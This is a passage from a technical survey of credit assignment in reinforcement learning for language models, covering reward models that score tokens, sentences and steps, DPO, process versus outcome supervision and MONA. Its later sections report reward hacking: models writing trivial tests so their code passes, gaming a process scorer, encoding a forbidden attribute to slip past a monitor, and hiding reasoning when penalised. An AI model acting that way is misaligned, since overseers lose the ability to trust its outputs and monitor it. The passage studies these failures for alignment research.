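In their dialogue experiment, the average reward during training was 5.78 with the score given only at the end, 6.44 with it spread evenly over all tokens, and 6.55 with it spread by attention weights. Even spreading therefore accounted for most of the gain. When a small model learned to write positive film reviews, attention weights reached 8.32, compared with 7.21 for the score at the end and 6.60 for even spreading. Li and colleagues later tested attention weights on their question-answering task, and the final reward scores were lower than with plain PPO. LLaMA-7B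 scored −0.43 with attention weights and 1.46 with plain PPO, and LLaMA3-8B scored 2.48 and 3.97.

### Reward models that score sentences and segments

A token's contribution is hard to judge because the token may be only part of a word. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) divide responses into sentences instead. A sentence's reward is the model's score after the sentence minus its score before it. The response's overall score is a weighted sum of these rewards, and they train the model by fitting the overall score to preferences between whole responses with the Bradley–Terry loss.

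The weights are essential because if they were all equal, everything would cancel except the final score and the prompt's score, leaving an ordinary reward model. With learned weights, the scores in the middle of the response also affect the total, so training adjusts them too. But the weights depend on the finished response, so this method also breaks the rule against looking ahead. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models predict preferences, the sentence model was 2.7 points more accurate than an ordinary one trained on the same data.

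In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) use shorter units, such as phrases. They start a new segment wherever the language model is very uncertain about the next token, because they assume that the beginning of a phrase is harder to predict than the rest. The reward model scores each segment, and the response's score is the average of these scores.

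Yin and colleagues chose the average because the preferred responses in their data seemed better on average, but the reinforcement learning that follows maximises the sum. They adjust each segment's reward for the usual mean and spread at its position in the response, and the method depends heavily on this adjustment. With it, the trained model won 31.1 percent of comparisons with a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test that corrects for response length. Without it, the model won 19.6 percent, less than the 27.1 percent it won when trained with an ordinary reward model.

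### Credits from probabilities

In mathematics, a natural total is the probability that the solution is correct. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate h, the probability that a step makes the solution go wrong, given that it was still on track before. The probability of a correct solution is the product of the values of 1 − h, and each step's reward is the logarithm of its factor:

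reward of step t = log(1 − h(t))

If h is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 for three steps, the solution is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. The rewards are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.105, which add up to −0.904, the logarithm of 0.405. No reward is positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. The method assumes that once a solution goes wrong, it stays wrong.

Zhang and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping of the original reward. But their potential isn't 0 at the end of the solution, so a policy trained on these rewards maximises the average log probability instead of the average probability. As with other products, this can change how policies rank.

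Zhang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 48.5 percent with these rewards alone, compared with 43.7 percent for a model trained only on automatic checks of the final answer. Nearly half of this difference comes from four more correct answers on one benchmark with 30 problems. A model trained with both kinds of reward averaged 49.7 percent.

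These step credits were learned from labels on whole solutions and from marks showing the first wrong step in each incorrect solution. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the marks mattered by using a reward model to choose the best of 128 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct 56.6 percent of the time when the reward model was trained with all the marks, 47.6 percent with a tenth of them and 38.2 percent with none. Taking the most common answer was correct 44.8 percent of the time.

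Direct preference optimization (DPO) produces token credits without a separate reward model. It trains the language model itself on preferences between whole responses, using this score in the Bradley–Terry formula:

score of a response = β log [π(response) / π_ref(response)]

Here π_ref is the model before this training, both probabilities are conditional on the prompt, and β is a positive constant. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the score is a sum of token scores:

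score of token t = β log [π(token t | text so far) / π_ref(token t | text so far)]

Suppose β is 0.1. If training raises the probability of one token from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the next token's from 0.5 to 0.4, their scores are 0.069 and −0.022. If training finds the exact optimum, these scores are the tokens' advantages for a goal that also penalises moving away from the original model. In practice, the loss compares only totals, so it does not determine the step scores.

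Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that uses the same kind of log-ratio but learns from solutions labeled correct or incorrect. When they used it to choose among 128 finished solutions on the MATH500 benchmark, its accuracy was 53.0 percent, against 49.2 percent for an ordinary outcome reward model. But when they used its scores to decide which unfinished solutions to continue, its accuracy with one 7-billion-parameter model was 52.6 percent, against 60.7 percent for the outcome model and 64.1 percent for conditional rewards. Ranking finished solutions well therefore didn't guarantee useful scores for unfinished ones. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes a related method that learns implicit step rewards for agents from preferences between trajectories.

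These methods make different assumptions about how a total divides:

| Method | Credit for a part | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Even spreading | An equal share of the score | Every token contributes equally |
| Attention weights | A share in proportion to attention | The tokens that the reward model draws on most earned the score |
| Token differences (RED) | The change in the reward model's score | A model trained on finished responses can also score unfinished ones |
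| Sentence rewards | The weighted change in score over a sentence | The weights reflect how much each sentence matters |
| Segment rewards | The segment's own score | A response is as good as its average segment |
| Conditional rewards | The logarithm of the probability that the step is sound | A solution never recovers from a wrong step |
| DPO log-ratios | The change in the token's log-probability | Training raised the probability of the tokens that made responses better |

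### Better results or just faster learning

A redistribution that leaves the best policy unchanged can do more than speed up learning. Training rarely finds the best policy, so better credit can also lead to a better final model, though Chan and colleagues didn't necessarily expect big improvements in final performance.

Comparing PPO with VinePPO is a good test because they differ only in how they estimate values. After the same number of training solutions per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 46.0 percent of the MATH test problems with VinePPO, 42.8 percent with PPO and 36.4 percent with GRPO. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 23.0, 18.1 and 17.8 percent. On easier school problems, VinePPO led PPO by 1.2 points with the larger model and 3.3 with the smaller.

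The solutions that VinePPO generates only to estimate values don't count towards this budget, but they make each update up to two times slower for the larger model and up to five times slower for the smaller. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and about a third with the smaller. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that VinePPO had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which faster learning alone wouldn't explain.

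We can compare giving one score per response with scoring each part, using the same preference-trained reward model for both. The table shows win rates on two instruction-following benchmarks, with AlpacaEval corrected for length. Qiu and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model, while Yin and colleagues used a fixed reference model.

| Reward model and size of language model | AlpacaEval, one score | AlpacaEval, scores for parts | Arena-Hard, one score | Arena-Hard, scores for parts |
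|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sentences, 3B | 60.3 | 60.3 | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Trained on sentences, 8B | 63.4 | 71.5 | 58.7 | 63.0 |
| Trained on segments, 3.8B | 27.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Ordinary, split by sentence, 3B | 56.0 | 57.9 | 74.9 | 48.8 |
| Ordinary, split by sentence, 8B | 59.7 | 65.0 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary, split by segment, 3.8B | 27.1 | 14.4 | 31.3 | 11.1 |

In the first three rows, scoring the parts did at least as well as giving one score per response, and usually better. When the reward model had been trained to score only whole responses, dividing its score among the parts helped one model and badly hurt the other two on Arena-Hard. Finer credit can therefore improve the trained model, but it is safer if the reward model has been trained to score parts. All these runs had a fixed amount of training, so some of the models given one score per response might have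 caught up with more.

Scoring smaller parts of a sequence doesn't always give better results. Yin and colleagues also trained a reward model that scores every token. The resulting language model won 27.2 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons, compared with 31.3 percent when they used an ordinary reward model. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, training the 3-billion-parameter model with token rewards made its AlpacaEval responses more than four times as long as training it with an ordinary reward model did, but the win rate was no higher.

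### Credit in long agent tasks

Agents that shop online or search through simulated rooms may make dozens of decisions before they receive one score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, counts 31 methods for agents or for both agents and reasoning, and 21 for reasoning alone. Fresh rollouts are harder to use with these agents because a program can't always return a website to an earlier state.

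Some methods instead compare attempts that pass through the same state. If three agents reach the same search page and the one that refines its query does best, the refinement gets extra credit. But the final scores also depend on what the agents did afterwards, so with only a few attempts the difference may be luck. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) concludes from earlier work that how training generates and branches attempts determines which decisions share credit and which get their own estimates.

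*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts how much the step credit changes the whole trajectory's credit. It derives the weight that minimises the expected squared error, which is roughly the share of the variance in returns that the choice of action explains. If returns after a certain page have a variance of 4 and the choice of action accounts for 1, the method gives the step credit a weight of about a quarter. When later events explain nearly all the variance, it falls back on the trajectory's credit. The method consistently improved results for three language models on household, shopping and science tasks, without a critic or extra rollouts.

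*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two kinds of credit at each decision according to how unlikely the model's response was compared with its other responses in the trajectory. The method assumes that less likely responses mark the important decisions, but this can be wrong if an agent makes a serious mistake with confidence. It had the highest average success rates among the methods compared on household and shopping tasks, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

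*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the language model itself as a critic once the outcome of an attempt is known. The model reassesses each step to refine the estimated Q-values, without training a separate value network.

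## When steps should be judged one at a time

The credits in the previous section are all calculated from a score for the whole sequence, so errors in that score carry over to them. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets 1/4, which is correct. The same trick correctly turns 19/95 into 1/5, but it turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. Checking only the final answer rewards the trick on the first two problems. Fresh continuations wouldn't reveal the error either, because crossing out the digits always leads to the right answer on those problems. A teacher who reads the working rejects the trick on all three.

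### When a judge can do better than the outcome

One reason to judge steps directly is that faulty reasoning can still reach a correct result. This matters most when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as in a proof, or when later problems are harder to solve by luck.

Some steps can also be judged without knowing what comes next. For example, a judge can check whether a line of algebra follows from the line above, or whether a request to a weather service names the right city. By contrast, the value of the assistant's opening question in the earlier example depends on the user's reply. A judge who knows the task well enough can still assess such a step by predicting where it leads.

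Waiting for the outcome can be expensive or dangerous. A pharmacist checks a prescription before the patient takes the drug, and an engineer would rather stop an agent before it deletes a database than label the deletion bad afterwards. In long tasks, the final outcome may also be weak evidence of whether an early step was good, as in Emadi's examples.

A drawback of judging each step is that the judge's errors accumulate. If a judge is right about each step 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a flawless ten-step solution gets ten favourable verdicts only 35 percent of the time. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models judge steps in tasks that require several tools, such as a search engine and a calculator. Each model saw a faulty step and a person's correction of it, and had to pick the better one. With ties counted as half, the best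 of 16 models from 2024 scored 80.2 percent and the average was 67.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models probably do better, but checking the final answer requires only one verdict per task.

### Correctness, prospects and progress

A step score can measure whether the step is right in itself, how good the prospects are after it, or how much it changed those prospects. These are local correctness, the Q-value and the advantage. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem, and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer:

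| Step | Local correctness | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Finds a useful factorisation | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Switches to a valid but longer method | 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

The third step contains no error but makes success less likely. The slip has a Q-value of 0.1 instead of 0 because the model sometimes corrects such slips.

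The differences grow when a training program adds the scores up. If the model restates the problem five times, it gets 5 points from correctness scores, 2 from Q-values and 0 from advantages. The first two scores therefore reward padding, as happened in the training runs that led Cheng and colleagues to develop PURE.

### Why any policy's advantage works as a step reward

Knox and colleagues showed that an agent can safely treat the optimal policy's exact advantages as rewards. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* extends this result to the advantages of any policy.

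Call that policy μ. The Q-value of an action is its reward plus the average value of the next state, so

Adv_μ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_μ(next state)] − V_μ(s)

Now let another policy, π, produce the trajectories, and add up these advantages along the way. Each state's value enters once with a plus sign, as the next state, and once with a minus sign, as the current state. Only the two ends remain:

E[Σ Adv_μ] = E[Σ r] + V_μ(end) − V_μ(start) = J(π) − J(μ)

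The value at the end is 0, and the value at the start is μ's expected return, J(μ). This identity is the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Since J(μ) does not depend on π, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest return.

The robot with the cup illustrates the lemma. Its policy went round the chair half the time, for a return of 3, and squeezed past it the other half, for a return of 1, so the starting state was worth 2. The detour therefore has an advantage of +1 and the squeeze −1. The later steps have advantages of 0 because they involve no choice, so each sequence's advantages add up to its return minus the value of the starting state. On average, using advantages amounts to what Ng, Harada and Russell call potential-based shaping, with μ's values as the potential.

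In practice, a model has to estimate the advantages. If its typical error per step is e (the root mean square), Jia and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best by at most

2H√C · e + the shortfall of the reinforcement learning algorithm

Here C is the coverage coefficient for the steps on which e was measured, now taken over all policies. Returns lie between 0 and 1. With ten steps, C = 2 and e = 0.01, the first term is 0.28, so small errors can matter in the worst case.

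The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a bad policy's advantages are useful for learning. Suppose μ sets each switch on the 20-switch lock at random. Getting the first switch right raises the chance of opening the lock by less than one in a million, while getting the last one right, if the others are already right, raises it from one half to 1. These advantages lead to the correct code in principle, but nobody could estimate the first switch's advantage from a reasonable number of attempts. A policy that sometimes succeeds gives much clearer advantages.

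### Why adding up Q-values can fail

Jia and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which Q-values lead to the wrong policy. We can picture a solver who first picks a hard or an easy method and then applies it carefully or carelessly. The choice of method earns nothing. The hard method earns 1 if applied carefully and 0 if not, while the easy method earns 2/3 if applied carefully and 1/2 if not. The best plan is to apply the hard method carefully.

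The policy μ picks the hard method and is always careless. Under μ, choosing the hard method has a Q-value of 0 and choosing the easy one has a Q-value of 1/2. At the second step, the Q-values are the rewards. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus what μ would earn from the same state, which is 0 at the start, 0 after choosing the hard method and 1/2 after choosing the easy one.

| Plan | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
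|---|---|---|---|
| Hard method, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Hard method, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Easy method, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Easy method, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values applies the easy method carefully and earns 2/3, when it could have earned 1. The sum counts the later reward twice, because the Q-value of the easy method already includes a later reward of 1/2 and the second step's Q-value adds the later reward again. The advantages sum to exactly the true returns here because J(μ) is 0.

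The agent has to add up the advantages under μ. If it looked only one step ahead, it would choose the easy method, which has the higher immediate advantage (1/2 against 0) because μ makes poor use of the hard one. Under the optimal policy, the hard method has an advantage of 0 and the easy one −1/3, so looking one step ahead would be enough.

A program can safely use Q-values to choose among several next steps from the same state. The state's value is the same for all of them, so subtracting it does not change their ranking. Problems arise when Q-values are used as rewards over many steps, which Jia and colleagues identify as a common practice in training language models.

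### Step scores that select answers

Experiments use step scores either to choose the best-scoring solution from many candidates or to train a policy to earn high scores through reinforcement learning. Choosing among solutions doesn't change the model that generates them, so the model can't learn to exploit the scorer's errors.

The early comparisons were on mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used reward models both to select answers and to train policies. On school-level problems, process and outcome supervision led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. But correct reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best result lowered the rate of reasoning errors among solutions with correct final answers to 3.4 percent, from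 14.0 percent in the best earlier work.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* used its process reward model only to select answers. The model was trained on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Given 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, it chose a correct one 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. This comparison is uneven because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. In the smaller experiment mentioned in the first section, one large model labelled the same solutions for both kinds of supervision, and process supervision still did better.

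Nath and colleagues repeated the comparison on tool use, again using the reward models only to select answers. They trained both reward models on synthetic data in which GPT-4o marked and corrected the steps of an 8-billion-parameter model. Each reward model then chose the best of 30 attempts at each of 485 tasks. On attempts by the original 8-billion-parameter model, the process model's choice was correct 42.7 percent of the time and the outcome model's 23.9 percent. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on good trajectories improved its attempts, and the process model's choice was then correct 60.3 percent of the time, about 11 points more than the outcome model's.

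That lead depends on the aggregation rule:

| How the step scores combine | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.3 |
| Mean | 25.7 |
| Minimum | 23.7 |
| Product | 23.1 |

The process model would have done far worse than the outcome model with any rule for combining step scores except the maximum. An agent that makes a bad request usually sees an error message and can try again, so the minimum and the mean give low scores to attempts that recovered. The product gives higher scores to short attempts. The maximum tends to come from a late step, when the agent has most of its results. The best version of the process model was also given the tools' replies, and without them its accuracy fell to 55.4 percent. So much of the winning score's success seems to come from reflecting how the attempt turned out. The researchers also appear to have chosen the rule by its results on the same benchmark,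 which makes the process model look somewhat better than it is.

Results were worse, at 49.5 percent, when the process model judged the thought, the choice of tool and the input separately. Nath and colleagues suggest that labels for such small pieces are noisier and leave the model less freedom to learn what makes a whole step good.

### Step scores that train a policy

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a scorer because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score. One answer is to use step scores only where the outcome provides no information. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does this for GRPO, which compares the scores of several solutions to the same problem.

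If all the solutions in a group are wrong, they all score 0, so none is better than the group's average and the policy learns nothing from the outcome. If the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, all eight solutions in a group of eight will be wrong 66 percent of the time. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 45.6 percent of the problems in one training set, and one pass through the data reduced this only to 39.9 percent.

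VeriGate trains on the final answers alone whenever a group contains both right and wrong ones. When every answer is wrong, it turns to a process reward model. The credit for a step is its reward-to-go in these scores, adjusted for the group's average and standard deviation as in GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the separate results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

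| Training signal | When step scores apply | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, GRPO | Never | 24.8 |
| Final answers, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version) | Never | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores | Always | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores | When every answer is wrong | 26.7 |
| Sums of later step scores | Always | 21.7 |
| Sums of later step scores (VeriGate) | When every answer is wrong | 27.8 |

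Relying on step scores alone seriously hurt performance, and restricting them to hopeless groups repaired the damage. The gain over ordinary GRPO is less clear. It is 3.0 points for this model and 1.6 for one with 7 billion parameters, but more than two thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from a single benchmark, AMC, and Dr. GRPO achieves most of that gain without step scores. The paper's headline improvements of about 20 and 12 percent are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, so a few extra correct answers on a hard benchmark can raise them substantially.

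Agrawal and colleagues also show that a policy trained on the product of step scores learned to produce what one particular scorer rewards, including a tidy step-by-step layout around a basic error. Its solutions had an average score of 0.51 from the process reward model used in training, but only 0.03 from a second one. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Almost none of the answers from either policy were correct, with average verifier rewards of 0.017 and 0.016.

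VeriGate sums the scores from each step onward, which can give earlier steps more credit than equally good later ones. If every solution in a group has four steps that each score 0.5, the sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, with an average of 1.25, so the first two steps get positive credit and the last two get negative credit. Removing the summing still lowered average accuracy to 25.3 percent, so counting later steps seems to help more than this bias hurts. Another weakness is that the gate uses the process reward model for the hardest problems, and Agrawal and colleagues found that the model's scores match correctness least well on hard benchmarks.

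### Approving steps by foresight

So far, the outcome has been a more trustworthy signal than the step scores. Step scores can be more trustworthy when an agent can influence how its outcome is measured. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this problem *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but not enough on its own.

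In one of their experiments, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. Suppose valid tests earn 1 point. If the tests are trivial, any code passes and earns another point, but if they are thorough, the model's code earns 0.6 on average. The totals are 2 and 1.6, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. The trained model did write trivial tests, all with the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate high-quality tests.

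MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It trains each step only on that step's own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

score of a step = immediate reward + approval

If the overseer gives thorough tests an approval of 0.5 and trivial ones 0, the first step scores 1.5 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones, so the model learns to write thorough tests. The reward the code earns later does not affect the training of the first step. In the experiment, the MONA model earned less measured reward than the ordinary model but did much better on the separate tests.

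Farquhar and colleagues also prove the general point with a causal diagram. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA removes the incentive to control anything after the current step. The overseer only has to withhold approval from steps whose use isn't apparent, even without recognising the hack.

Approval can come from people, another AI model, hand-written rules or a prediction market, but it must not use the observed consequences of the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step hacking could return when approval depended on outcomes. This restriction separates MONA from most of the step scores above. MONA deliberately changes which policy is best, whereas an advantage estimated from fresh continuations does not. Keeping the same best policy is valuable when the outcome reward is right, but if that reward favours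 trivial tests, the advantages favour them too.

However, an agent trained on approval can learn to act only as well as its overseer can foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat expectations of good play with Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who approved moves based on their expected results would have discouraged it. The overseer also has to assume that the agent will act sensibly after each approved step. In the example with two methods, an overseer who expects the solver to be careless will approve the easy method, and an agent that looks one step ahead will take it.

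There is some evidence that judging steps one at a time can greatly reduce performance. In Shani and colleagues' teaching experiment, the larger model trained on whole conversations clearly beat the one trained on a judge's predictions about single replies. Farquhar and colleagues found that better foresight improves the policy and that even noisy foresight can work well, but their tasks had two steps or took place on small grids. In January 2025, they advised against training the AI systems of that time with MONA, because the harm from incomprehensible strategies was still limited. They presented it as preparation for AI with strongly superhuman abilities.

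MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. A chatbot can still flatter the user in one reply, and an agent still has a reason to make a poor step look good to the overseer. Letting the agent argue for its step before the overseer decides gives the overseer more information, but it also makes persuasion more rewarding.

### When the step is a written thought

A judge that can read the agent's reasoning may see a bad plan before the agent acts on it, so judging steps seems safest in that case. But penalizing the reasoning can teach the agent to hide the plan instead of dropping it.

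Google tries to avoid this. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the safety documents for Google's model of that name, quotes the company's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google counts monitoring of written reasoning among its most effective safety techniques and wants to keep it informative. The review adds that such monitoring is getting harder anyway, partly because models can do more without writing down their reasoning, and perhaps also because of indirect training pressure.

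One of the MONA experiments was designed to produce this kind of concealment. A model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to approve them. The applicant's nationality helped predict how the loan would perform, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in its rewrites. MONA prevented this because it didn't reward the rewriting step for making the later decision more accurate. MONA can't remove the incentive when the concealment and its benefit fall within one step, as they do if a model thinks and answers before it receives any reward.

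The risk depends on whether the words are the work itself or a report on it. A proof needs its steps, so a model that omits a false line to avoid a penalty leaves a gap that a careful judge can see. But a model can skip a check without first writing "I will skip the check" in a private note. A judge can still read each step of such notes and raise an alarm, as long as the verdict isn't used in training.
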